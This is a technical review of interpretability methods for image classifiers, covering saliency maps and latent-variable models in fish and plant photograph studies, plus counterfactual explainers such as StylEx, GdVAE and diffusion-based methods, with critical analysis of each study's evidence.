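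An averaged map can also suggest a strategy that no single network uses. If half of the networks for the COVID-19 radiographs relied on the hospital's tag and half on the lungs, the averaged map would highlight both. Bykov and colleagues address this by clustering the maps of a single image with SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used on maps of many images. They varied the weights of one network by dropout instead of retraining it, and divided the maps for a Fashion-MNIST picture of trousers into seven clusters. The average of each cluster shows one pattern, and the size of the cluster shows how common that pattern is. Apicella and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard: publishing the averaged map with either the standard deviation of each pixel's attribution or the fraction of networks that rank the pixel among their top $k$.

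## Per-image maps and a latent-variable model compared on fish and plant photographs

Biologists often want to know which parts of an animal's body differ between populations. A classifier may accurately name the population from a photograph by relying on something other than the animal. *Connecting links with code* (2026), a review of AI in the study of how body shapes evolve, considers a model that recognises taxa with 95% accuracy. The model has scientific value only if biologists can find out which features it uses and whether they are biologically meaningful.

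In *Identifying geographically differentiated features of Ethopian Nile tilapia (Oreochromis niloticus) morphology*, Wöber, Curto and colleagues (2021) looked in two ways for features that vary with where the fish come from. They trained a neural network on photographs of the fish and made saliency maps of single images. They also fitted a latent-variable model to the whole collection, inspected its factors, and used them to classify the fish.

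### Fish from six lakes

The collection consists of 209 Nile tilapia from six Ethiopian lakes, with 26 (Lake Langano) to 40 (Lake Ziway) fish per lake. Wöber and colleagues photographed every fish from the left under field conditions, and a fixation pin is visible in some photographs. They converted the photographs to greyscale, scaled them so that all fish had the same length, and reduced them to 224 by 224 pixels. The task was to identify the lake each fish came from.

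They compared three descriptions of the fish. The traditional one uses landmarks, points that a person marks by hand, such as the tip of the snout, the centre of the eye and the places where the fins begin. Generalised Procrustes analysis then shifts, scales and rotates each fish's 14 landmarks to remove differences in position, size and orientation, which leaves 28 coordinates. The second description uses the features that a VGG-16 network learned from the photographs, starting from weights trained on ImageNet. The third uses factors from a Bayesian Gaussian process latent variable model (GP-LVM).

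VGG-16 is a classifier, but landmarks and factors need a separate one. Wöber and colleagues tried a Gaussian process classifier and a small Bayesian neural network with 20 hidden units. They tested every combination by dividing the fish into ten parts, training on nine and predicting the lake for the tenth, until each fish had been in the test part once. They did this ten times, reshuffling the fish between rounds.

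### How the latent-variable model describes a photograph

The GP-LVM describes fish $n$ by a list $z_n$ of $L$ factor values. The brightness of pixel $d$ in its photograph is

$$x_{nd} = f_d(z_n) + \text{noise}$$

In a linear latent-variable model, each function $f_d$ is a weighted sum of the factors. The GP-LVM leaves the form of $f_d$ open and treats it as a random draw from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under this distribution, the values of $f_d$ at any set of points are jointly normal, and a kernel gives the covariance between the values at two points:

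$$k(z, z') = \sigma^2 \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l\,(z_l - z'_l)^2\Big)$$

When two fish have nearly the same factor values, the covariance is close to its maximum $\sigma^2$, and the model predicts that their photographs will be nearly the same at every pixel. The covariance falls toward zero as the factor values get further apart, until one photograph provides almost no information about the other.

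Let $x_d$ now be the list of the 209 brightness values of pixel $d$, one per fish, $K$ the matrix of covariances between all pairs of fish, and $\lambda^{-1}$ the variance of the noise. The probability of the whole collection, given the factor values $Z$, is

$$p(X \mid Z) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \mathcal{N}\big(x_d;\, 0,\, K + \lambda^{-1} I\big)$$

with $D = 50{,}176$ pixels. Because all pixels share the same $K$, fitting the model amounts to arranging the fish so that those with similar photographs lie close together. The lake labels play no part in this. Damianou, Titsias and Lawrence (2014), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty on the Inputs of Gaussian Process Models*, note that a linear kernel turns the GP-LVM into probabilistic principal component analysis, a standard linear model.

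Early versions of the GP-LVM searched for a single best position for each fish. Damianou and colleagues describe two drawbacks of this. The model can overfit, and the fit typically improves with every added factor, so it gives no guidance on how many factors to use. The Bayesian version instead gives every fish a normal distribution over positions. With $Q(Z)$ for these distributions together, fitting maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the photographs:

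$$\log p(X) \ge \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log p(X \mid Z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(Q(Z)\,\|\,p(Z)\big)$$

The expectation is high if the factors reproduce the photographs well. The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ is from the prior $p(Z)$, under which every factor of every fish follows a standard normal distribution. If a factor does not help reproduce the photographs, moving it away from the prior only lowers the bound, so fitting leaves it at the prior. In the fish study, the bound was highest with 100 factors.

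### Relevance weights

The weights $\alpha_l$ in the kernel determine how much each factor matters. Suppose two fish differ by 1 in factor $l$ and in no other. If $\alpha_l = 4$, the correlation between their noise-free pixel values is $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, so their photographs may look very different. If $\alpha_l = 0.01$, the correlation is 0.995 and the photographs must be almost the same. Fitting drives the weights of unneeded factors almost to zero, which is called automatic relevance determination. Wöber and colleagues used the weights to rank the 100 factors.

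A factor with a high weight in the GP-LVM helps to reproduce the photographs, but it may be unrelated to the lake. A background that is bright in some photographs and dark in others covers thousands of pixels, so its factor can rank near the top. The weight also reflects how quickly the image changes as the factor varies, so a factor with a large but steady effect can rank below one with a smaller, more irregular effect.

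The Gaussian process classifier uses the same kind of kernel, but its inputs are the factors and its output is the lake, so a high weight means that the factor helps to predict the lake. The study ranks factors twice, once to choose 14 of them and once to find which of the 14 differ most between lakes.

### A map for the whole collection

To see what a factor represents, the analyst can vary it in the fitted model and watch which pixels change. Wöber, Mehnen and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in detail in *Investigating Explanatory Factors of Machine Learning Models for Plant Classification*.

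1. Set all factors to their averages over the collection.
2. Give factor $l$ the value that it has for the first fish and generate an image. Do the same with its value for every other fish.
3. Compute the variance of each pixel over the generated images.

The resulting map is

$$V_l(d) = \text{Var}_n\big[f_d(\bar z_1, \dots, z_{nl}, \dots, \bar z_L)\big]$$

where a bar marks an average. If a factor has a variance of 1, and one unit of it linearly changes a belly pixel by 0.1 and a background pixel by 0.02, the map assigns them 0.01 and 0.0004. The effect on the belly is five times as large, but its score is 25 times as large, so the map can understate a weak effect on the background. The variance also discards the direction of the change. To find out whether the belly becomes brighter or darker, the analyst has to look at the generated images.

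Holding the other factors at their averages can hide an effect completely. Suppose a pixel's brightness is $z_1 z_2$ and both factors average zero. Varying either factor while the other is zero changes nothing, so both maps are blank at that pixel even though its brightness varies from fish to fish. Repeating the procedure from several starting points would reveal the effect.

### Accuracy with and without the background

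Wöber and colleagues inspected the factor maps and found that some of the highest-ranked factors changed the background. They therefore made two selections of 14 factors each, to match the 14 landmarks. The first contained the factors with the highest relevance weights, and the second contained the highest-ranked factors left after they excluded, by eye, those with suspicious background variation.

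| Description of the fish | Gaussian process classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-placed landmarks | 70.7% | 75.0% |
| 14 top-ranked factors | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| 14 factors after excluding background | 72.1% | 74.4% |

VGG-16 reached 93.3%, and always guessing Lake Ziway, the largest class, would give 19%.

The study uses McNemar's test to check whether two classifiers differ by more than chance. The test counts the fish that only one of them classifies correctly. If one classifier alone is right about ten fish and the other alone is right about four, the p-value is 0.18, the probability that 14 tosses of a fair coin split at least this unevenly. VGG-16 and the top-ranked factors were significantly better than landmarks and the Gaussian process classifier, with p-values far below 0.001. The factors without background were not significantly better, with p-values of 0.80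 and 0.37.

The study also reports a measure it calls mutual information. VGG-16 scored 2.53 bits, close to the 2.57 bits needed to specify a fish's lake. The formula uses only the predicted probabilities and the frequencies of the lakes, not each fish's true lake. The score therefore shows that the network was almost certain about nearly every fish, although it named the wrong lake for about 14 of them in an average round.

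Excluding the background factors lowered the Gaussian process classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, or 43 fish. Wöber and colleagues conclude that technical artefacts correlated with the lake had contributed to the performance of the top-ranked factors. This is plausible, but the fall could have had other causes too. A factor that changes the background may also change the fish, so excluding it may discard information about the body. The replacement factors also had lower relevance weights.

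Third, the background may have acted as a suppressor, meaning that it did not differ between lakes but helped the classifier correct for the lighting. Training a classifier on photographs with the fish cut out would help to separate these explanations, but the study does not include this test. Accuracy well above 19% would show that the background contains information about the lake.

### The fixation pin

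For each lake, Wöber and colleagues took the fish that the VGG-16 network had assigned to it with the highest probability and made an LRP saliency map. The maps for Hawassa, Koka and Ziway gave no reason for concern. Those for Chamo and Langano highlighted parts of the background as well as the fish, and the map for Tana highlighted the fixation pin. The Ziway photograph also contained a pin, but its map did not highlight it. In further examples, which they chose because the problem was visible, the maps highlighted dirt particles, the background or the pin.

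Grad-CAM agreed with LRP about the backgrounds of the Chamo and Langano fish, but its map of the Tana fish raised no concern. This disagreement may be because VGG-16's Grad-CAM grid is too coarse to separate a pin from the fish beside it, or because LRP highlighted a small object with sharp edges that hardly affected the network's output. The article identifies the software but not the LRP rule, which matters because maps made with the $z^+$ rule barely change with the class they are supposed to explain.

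Painting over the pin and running the network again would settle which map was right. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the source tag on their horse photographs, but the fish study doesn't report such a test or say how many of the 209 maps highlighted an artefact. Its maps are therefore good grounds for suspecting that VGG-16 used the pin and the background, but they cannot show how much of the 93.3% depended on those features.

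### A significance test for map pixels

Two people looking at the same heat map may disagree about which regions stand out, so Wöber and colleagues devised a permutation test to make the choice of regions reproducible. They applied it to the LRP, Grad-CAM and factor maps.

1. Smooth the map by replacing each value with a weighted average of the surrounding 5 by 5 pixels.
2. Shuffle the values of the original map randomly over all positions, and smooth the shuffled map in the same way.
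3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times. The p-value of a pixel is the share of shuffles in which the smoothed value at its position is at least as high as in the real map.
4. Keep the pixels with a p-value below 0.001.

A pixel passes if high values are more concentrated around it than they would be if scattered at random. This tests spatial clustering and uses neither the network nor its output. In the output of an edge detector, pixels along the outline of the fish would pass. If a network relied on isolated pixels scattered over the image, a correct map might have no passing pixels.

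The test is especially lenient towards smooth maps. Suppose a map consists of 14 by 14 flat blocks, each with a random value between 0 and 1, and smoothing averages 25 pixels. Shuffling breaks up the blocks, so the average at any position has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $0.29/\sqrt{25}$, or about 0.06. The threshold of 0.001 lies 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, at about 0.68. The interior of every block with a higher value passes, so nearly a third of a meaningless map counts as significant. Grad-CAM maps are even smoother than this example.

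Testing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image requires 50,176 tests, so at a threshold of 0.001 about 50 pixels would pass by chance even in a map without any spatial pattern. Neighbouring pixels share most of their smoothing window, so these false positives tend to occur in small clumps, which a reader could mistake for a response to a speck of dirt.

The test is still useful for its original purpose, because everyone who applies it to the same map with the same settings will mark nearly the same regions. But the classifier may not rely on a region that the test marks as significant, and a deletion test would have to confirm that it does.

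### Carrots and beets

Excluding factors by eye brings back the human judgement that the permutation test was meant to reduce. Wöber and colleagues automated this step in the plant study. Their photographs came from field experiments with mobile robots near Vienna, and the task was to distinguish a crop from surroundings such as soil, stones and other plants. One dataset had 700 images for carrots (*Daucus carota*) and the other had 331 for beets (*Beta vulgaris*). They converted each image to a single channel, $2G - R - B$, in which green plants are bright and soil is dark.

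The GP-LVM needed 150 factors for both datasets, the largest number the researchers tried. They sorted the factors by relevance weight and cut off the list where the differences between successive weights became small, which left 43 factors for carrots and 25 for beets. Of these, they kept the factors whose values correlated with the label under Spearman's rank correlation at a significance level of 0.1, which left 14 for carrots and 11 for beets.

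They also tried a convolutional autoencoder. This neural network has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the list. The numbers are the latent factors, and varying one of them produces a map, as with the GP-LVM. For carrots, 13 of the autoencoder's 20 factors passed the correlation test, and for beets, 7 of 10 did. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then used the factors from either model. The table gives its mean accuracy over ten rounds of five-fold testing.

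| Method | Carrots | Beets |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.24% | 96.10% |
| GP-LVM factors | 92.08% | 94.31% |
| Autoencoder factors | 92.38% | 93.28% |

VGG-16's error rate differed significantly from those of the other methods for carrots but not for beets. One sentence in the results section reverses the two datasets, but the abstract, the discussion and a figure caption match the result given here.

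Wöber and colleagues made LRP maps for all plant images in the test part on which VGG-16 had done best. In 2 of 66 carrot images and 1 of 46 beet images, the map highlighted a neighbouring plant even though the network had classified the image correctly. Because the counts are so small, the 95% confidence intervals for the rate of such faults run from below 1% to about 11% for both crops. Checking every image in a test part is still an improvement on the fish study's selected examples.

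Wöber and colleagues suggest that the network may have owed its higher accuracy to such regions. The results for carrots do not support this. A test part contained about 140 images, so misclassifying both faulty images without the neighbouring plants would have lowered the network's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, and its lead over the other methods was about 6 points. The network could also have used neighbouring plants in ways that LRP did not highlight, but the study has no evidence of that.

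A more serious weakness of the automatic selection is that a factor representing a shortcut will pass a test for correlation with the label. In the fish study, a factor for a background that differed between lakes would have passed, although Wöber and colleagues excluded such factors by eye. The test removes factors unrelated to the label, which are mostly harmless, but about four of 43 such factors would still pass at a significance level of 0.1.

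Several of the selected plant factors show soil and other background. Wöber and colleagues describe this as important background information, yet they count a neighbouring plant in an LRP map as a fault. The cases differ slightly, because soil is part of what the classifier has to recognise, whereas a neighbouring plant is not part of the crop in the picture. Still, the absence of reported faults in the GP-LVM and the autoencoder is partly due to the study's definition of a fault.

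### Two classifiers instead of one explanation

The fish and plant studies compare two ways of building a classifier that people can inspect. They do not use the latent factors to explain VGG-16, which never receives them as input. In the fish study, VGG-16 and the 14 top-ranked factors had almost the same accuracy but may have used different evidence, so the fall to 72.1% does not estimate how accurate VGG-16 would be without the background. Measuring that would require removing the backgrounds and pins from the photographs and retraining the network.

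Replacing the network makes the classifier easier to check, because it receives only 14 numbers per fish and a person can look at the map of each number before using it. Checking the network equally thoroughly would take 209 saliency maps, and another 209 after every retraining.

The factors also support a conclusion about the fish as a group, which single LRP maps do not. With background factors excluded, both classifiers ranked factors for the front part of the back as most important for distinguishing the lakes, followed by the belly, the rear part of the back and, to some extent, the tail fin. The landmark analysis identified the snout and both ends of the dorsal fin, so it agrees with the factors about the front part of the back. This agreement is the best evidence that the selected factors describe real anatomy, because landmark coordinates don't include background brightness or the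 presence of a pin. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence, since some factors represent skin markings, which landmarks do not capture.

But a factor's map does not show everything that the factor's value depends on. In Haufe and colleagues' example with two pixels, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. If $s$ and $d$ are latent factors, varying $s$ changes only pixel 1, so the map of $s$ is blank at pixel 2. To work out $s$ for a real image, however, the model has to compute $x_1 - x_2$, which depends on both pixels. If pixel 1 lies on the fish and pixel 2 on the background, the map of $s$ shows only fish, but altering the background still changes the model's value for $s$ and the prediction of any classifier that uses it.

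This qualifies Wöber and colleagues' claim in the plant study that all the factors behind a classification are known and visualised. Their maps show which pixels a factor changes in generated images. Mapping what the classifier depends on would require altering the pixels of a real image, inferring the factor values again and recording the new prediction. Neither study did this, so neither measured the faithfulness of the combined system the way deletion tests attempt to for a network.

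The ten reshuffled rounds show how accuracy and the ranking of factors varied, but not whether the LRP maps were stable. In every round, one network classified each fish without having trained on it, so ten LRP maps per fish could have been compared, each from a different network. Counting how many of the ten maps of the Tana fish highlighted the pin would have helped show whether the networks regularly relied on it or whether it might have been an accident of a single training run.

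The stability of the factors is equally uncertain. The rankings from the ten rounds all refer to the same numbered factors, so Wöber and colleagues apparently fitted the GP-LVM only once, to all 209 photographs. Bitzer and Williams (2010), in *Kick-starting GPLVM Optimization via a Connection to Metric MDS*, describe fitting a GP-LVM as difficult and prone to local optima, so another starting point could lead to other factors. Fitting the model to all the photographs also gave it a small advantage over VGG-16, because the test images, though not their labels, helped to shape the factors.

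### Later work

Five researchers from the fish study took part in a 2022 follow-up, listed on Technikum Wien's staff page *Wilfried Wöber*. The follow-up left out the neural network classifier and its saliency maps, so it does not repeat the comparison. The researchers used the 209 Ethiopian fish and 462 from Uganda to test whether factors learned without labels separate fish populations better than landmarks do. For the Ethiopian fish, the GP-LVM had 125 factors instead of 100. The researchers again inspected the maps by eye and kept 26 factors, after removing noisy ones and those focused on mounting pins or other background.

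A latent-variable model can thus detect an object as small as a pin if it has enough factors. But more factors mean more maps to inspect, and the follow-up describes automating this inspection as an open problem.

Others have used the GP-LVM outside image analysis. In *Scalable Amortized GPLVMs for Single Cell Transcriptomics Data*, Zhao, Ravuri and colleagues (2024) adapted the Bayesian version to measurements of gene activity in single cells. They value the model because it is interpretable, but report that existing versions for large datasets were poor at grouping cells by type.

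Researchers still use landmarks. Three researchers from the fish study returned to Nile tilapia in *Exploring the morphological dynamics of Nile tilapia (Oreochromis niloticus Linn. 1758)* (Tibihika, Curto and colleagues, 2023), which used geometric morphometrics, the analysis of shape from landmarks. One argument for the GP-LVM was that placing landmarks by hand takes a long time, but software is now weakening that argument. *HusMorph* (2025) presents an app that learns to place landmarks automatically. Its developers tried it with four landmarks on 261 handheld photographs of Atlantic salmon and validated it on another 29.

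Researchers who classify fish with neural networks still check the networks with a few maps of single images. *Deep Learning-Based Assessment of European Seabass (Dicentrarchus labrax) Fillet Freshness and Quality* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to check whether its networks rely on the fish or on the background, with one image for each class of each quality measure. The strongest activations were generally on the fish or close to it. LRP highlighted only one of the pins in the Tana and Ziway photographs, which illustrates the risk of such a small sample. If a shortcut affects a tenth of the images in a class, the map of a single randomly chosen image will not show it nine times out of ten, even if the saliency method is perfectly faithful. A 90% chance of seeing it at least once would require 22 maps.

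## Latent factors learned to explain a given classifier

An analyst can use latent factors to explain a given classifier by changing one factor and checking whether the classifier's decision changes on the newly generated image, called a counterfactual image. Researchers can also use the classifier's output to train the generator, so that it learns to produce what the classifier responds to. The latent factors in the fish study, by contrast, do not explain VGG-16.

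### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder reads an image $x$ and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each latent factor, which define a normal distribution $q(z \mid x)$. The software draws factor values $z$ from this distribution, and the decoder turns them back into an image. For each image, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

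The expectation is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. The KL divergence keeps the distributions close to the prior, usually a standard normal distribution for every factor, so that values drawn from the prior also decode to plausible images. Fitting the Bayesian GP-LVM maximises the same kind of bound, but a VAE uses a neural network instead of the Gaussian process, and its encoder can compute the factors of a new image in one pass.

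### Factors selected by their influence on the output

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, divide the factors into two groups. The $K$ causal factors $\alpha$ should influence the classifier's output $Y$, and the $L$ other factors $\beta$ describe the remaining variation in the images. A generator $g$ turns both groups into an image. The classifier stays fixed, and training chooses the generator that maximises

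$$I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(\alpha, \beta)),\, p(X)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how closely the generated images match the dataset. For a VAE, it is the bound given above. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of this match relative to the mutual information $I(\alpha; Y)$, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the classifier's answer once $\alpha$ is known:

$$I(\alpha; Y) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[H(Y \mid \alpha)\big]$$

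Suppose a classifier outputs "3" and "8" equally often, so the uncertainty $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If the probability of "8" is 90% when $\alpha$ is positive and 10% when it is negative, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A factor for slant that leaves the probability at 50% has zero mutual information.

Mutual information normally measures association, not causal influence. If high values of $\alpha$ tended to occur with thick strokes, $I(\alpha; Y)$ would include the effect of thickness. Information flow, a causal measure, avoids this by setting $\alpha$ directly instead of observing it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the two measures are equal in their model, because the model draws all factors independently and the factors affect the output only through the image. They caution that the causal interpretation depends on these modelling decisions.

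The measure also averages over $\beta$, which can hide an interaction between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose the classifier outputs "8" whenever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same sign. For any value of $\alpha$, the average probability of "8" is then 50%, so $I(\alpha; Y)$ is zero even though reversing the sign of $\alpha$ always changes the output. Making both factors causal solves the problem, since together they determine the output and share 1 bit of information with it.

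O'Shaughnessy and colleagues choose the number of factors in three steps.

1. Ignore the classifier and add $\beta$ factors until the generated images stop getting closer to the dataset.
2. Convert one of these into a causal factor, and raise $\lambda$ until the match is about as good as before.
3. Repeat the second step until the mutual information stops rising, and keep the settings from just before it levelled off.

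Analysing a linear generator shows what the objective rewards. If the pixels are independent with equal variance and the classifier's score is $a^\top x$, the best causal factor changes the image in proportion to $a$, and the other factors change it only in directions that leave the score unchanged. Since $a$ is the gradient of the score, a picture of the causal factor's effect is the same as the gradient map up to scale.

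A classifier that requires two conditions at once is harder to explain. With two causal factors and a small $\lambda$, the factors are near duplicates, since each moves the image towards satisfying both conditions. A larger $\lambda$ makes them differ, because duplicates cannot reproduce the variety of the data. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of $\lambda$ as well as on the classifier.

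O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a VAE to explain a convolutional network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. The procedure selected one causal factor and seven others, with $\lambda = 0.05$. Varying the causal factor changed the loops that distinguish the two digits, which changed the network's prediction. Varying the other factors changed the thickness and slant of the strokes but not the prediction.

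A second network classified T-shirts, dresses and coats from Fashion MNIST, and its explainer had two causal factors and four others. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replaced one factor at a time with a random value, regenerated the validation images, and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell considerably when they replaced a causal factor and hardly at all when they replaced one of the others. This works like a deletion test in which the altered images still look like clothes. However, this result was likely because training had selected the causal factors for their influence on the same network.

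### Different properties of the same pixels

A heat map shows where in an image the evidence is, but not which property of that region matters. For example, if a skin lesion covers two pixels, one classifier's score might rise with the lesion's brightness and another's with the contrast between the pixels, yet a heat map could highlight the same two pixels for both.

| | Brightness classifier, $x_1 + x_2$ | Contrast classifier, $x_1 - x_2$ |
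|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient map | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Change in score if both pixels rise by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Change in score if pixel 1 rises and pixel 2 falls by 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The two classifiers have identical heat maps, but a brightness factor and a contrast factor distinguish them. Their signed gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), also differ. In a photograph with thousands of pixels, though, few readers could recognise a texture from the pattern of gradient signs.

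O'Shaughnessy and colleagues make a similar point by comparing their factors with maps from LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and a fourth method. The maps mark pixels, but the loops of an 8, its thickness and its slant all involve the same pixels. The comparison is by eye and covers one 3 and one 8, so it is only an illustration.

Counterfactual images can also provide a check on a saliency map. The difference between the original and the altered image serves as the intervention in the infidelity measure. For example, raising both lesion pixels by 0.1 leaves the contrast score unchanged. The signed gradients correctly predict a change of 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, while their absolute values predict a change of 0.2.

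### A generator trained with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, which explains classifiers of larger and more detailed images. StylEx is based on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. StyleGAN2 has many internal "style coordinates", and changing one often changes a single visible attribute.

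A standard GAN never receives the classifier's output, so StylEx adds it in two places. The generator receives the classifier's output for the original image along with the encoder's description of that image. Training then penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original $x$ and the reconstruction $x'$:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = \text{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

where $C$ is the classifier. The penalty discourages the generator from leaving out small details that matter to the classifier.

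StylEx then searches for the coordinates that influence a chosen class, such as "dog".

1. Take images that the classifier does not assign to the class, change each style coordinate in both directions, and record the change in the class score.
2. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. Reject a coordinate if moving it either way raises the score.
3. Set aside the images for which this one change had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

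The researchers tested the result by changing up to ten coordinates and counting how many of 1,000 images switched class. The table compares StylEx with the same search in a standard GAN and with an earlier method that selects the coordinates whose values differ most between the labels.

| Classifier | StylEx | Search in a standard GAN | Earlier selection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease in retinal photographs | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
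| Age of a face, as perceived | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender of a face, as perceived | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Training the GAN with the classifier added less than one percentage point for faces, but it was essential for retinal photographs because the standard GAN generated only healthy retinas. Ten coordinates were too few for cats and dogs because the animals differ in so many ways, but changing 40 flipped the classifier's decision for 94% of the images.

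In a user study, participants watched animations of single coordinates and chose which of two belonged with an earlier example. They were right 92 to 98% of the time for StylEx and 65 to 91% for the earlier selection method. Guessing would give 50%. Other participants described the changes in a few words, and all of them used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. People could recognise the attributes and tell them apart, but the study did not test whether they could predict the classifier's behaviour on new images.

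*Explaining in Style* also warns that the edited images show what changes the classifier's output, which may differ from what changes the true label. If adding glasses changes the classifier's answer to "older", the cause may be a bias in its training data.

### Dermatologists describe the differences

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, three of whom had earlier traced COVID-19 predictions to a hospital's tag, audited five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. They published the audit as a preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), and in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

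They trained a separate GAN for each classifier on each of two datasets, one of photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for skin) and one of ordinary clinical photographs. Each GAN turned a reference image into a "benign" and a "malignant" version. Comparing these versions with each other, instead of with the original, helps avoid counting changes that the GAN makes to every image.

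DeGrave and colleagues also changed the discriminator so that it evaluates only whether an image looks real. In the earlier method they adapted, the discriminator compared generated images with real images that had received the same prediction. This could push a "malignant" version to imitate every typical feature of such images, including features the classifier ignores.

Two dermatologists examined pairs of images made from 92 clinical and 100 dermatoscopic reference images. They did not know which image in each pair the classifier had classified as malignant. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like a melanoma and which attributes differed. They could describe the attributes in their own words, so the researchers did not have to guess in advance which ones the classifiers used.

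For every classifier, the most frequent difference was a darker lesion, which usually appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. Other attributes had less medical justification, such as visible skin grooves, which favoured a benign answer in two classifiers, and a pinker background, which influenced most classifiers. The classifier that agreed most with the dermatologists was less accurate than some of the others.

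DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of colour without a GAN, by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermatoscopic images with a formula and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker shifted the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and those of another, Scanoma, towards malignant, as the counterfactual images had indicated. This test is the strongest evidence in the study, but it covers only colour, because no reliable method exists for editing most of the other attributes separately.

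In their view, saliency maps would probably have missed most of what the dermatologists found, such as darker pigmentation, the number of colours in a lesion, and redness, because these attributes overlap in the same place or spread across the whole image. This is plausible but untested, since the dermatologists did not annotate saliency maps under the same blinded procedure. A map could still have highlighted the background skin without showing that its colour was the reason.

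The frequency of an attribute does not measure its importance to a classifier, because frequency also depends on how many images the attribute applies to, how easily the GAN can make the change, and how readily a dermatologist notices it.

### Classifying from the latent space

StylEx and the dermatology audit explain existing classifiers. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, build the classifier into the latent-variable model instead. Each class $y$ has a normal distribution of factor values with mean $\mu_y$, which the decoder can display as a typical image, or prototype. The model classifies an image by applying Bayes' rule to its factors. If the two classes $c$ and $k$ share the covariance matrix $\Sigma_z$, the log odds of class $c$ are linear in the factors:

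$$f(z) = w^\top z + b, \qquad w = \Sigma_z^{-1}(\mu_c - \mu_k)$$

A formula then gives the counterfactual. To move the log odds to a requested value $\delta$ by the shortest route, the model changes the factors to

$$z' = z + \frac{\delta - f(z)}{w^\top w}\, w$$

For example, let $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = 0$. An image with factors (0.8, 0.5) has log odds of 1.6, or a probability of 83%. Requesting even odds ($\delta = 0$) moves the image to (0, 0.5). The second factor stays the same because the classifier does not use it.

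On CIFAR-10, the GdVAE reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a similar VAE with an ordinary classifier attached. More elaborate data preparation raised the GdVAE's accuracy to 76.8%, well below the roughly 87% of the ResNet-20 networks in the retraining experiments. The comparison with the similar VAE is fairer because Haselhoff and colleagues deliberately kept their networks small.

The formula is exact for the factors, but the user sees a decoded image. When Haselhoff and colleagues fed decoded face images back into the model, its probabilities correlated with the requested ones at 0.81. Moving straight towards the other class's prototype raised the correlation to 0.89 but made the images less realistic.

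The prototypes of a classifier for smiling looked female, which Haselhoff and colleagues interpret as a sign of bias. The classifier's accuracy is only weak evidence for this, because the gap between women (91.1%) and men (89.9%) is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs for men (1.4 points). The formula for $w$ is another reason for caution, because it contains only the difference between the prototypes. If both look equally female, gender cancels out and does not affect the decision.

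### Diffusion models

Most recent counterfactual methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a realistic image in many small steps. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) write that the field moved to diffusion models because VAEs produce blurred images and GANs are unstable to train. A typical method adds noise to a photograph, then removes it while steering the image towards another class. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first to steer this process with the classifier's gradients.

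Better images do not guarantee better explanations. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the gradients can produce artefacts or adversarial changes, which alter the decision without altering anything meaningful. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) measures how often this happens by counting a counterfactual as successful only if it changes the decisions of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it, since noise that exploits one network's weights should not fool the other.

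They tested classifiers with planted shortcuts. In one task, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness also predicted the label in 98% of the training images. In the other task, the label was blond hair and the shortcut was gender. The table gives the success rates for ResNet-18 classifiers, and the speed for faces.

| Method | Success, squares | Success, faces | Images per second |
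|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0% | 20.0% | 0.01 |
| ACE | 0.0% | 26.5% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 6.5% | 12.0% | 1.25 |
| SCE | 36.0% | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE (Bender and Morik) | 17.5% | 42.0% | 12.04 |

Most attempts failed, except those by SCE on faces. Bender and Morik describe SCE as slightly better than their own method, DiDAE, but SCE's success rates were about twice as high. DiDAE's clear advantage is its speed, and it can also change one property at a time where several overlap.

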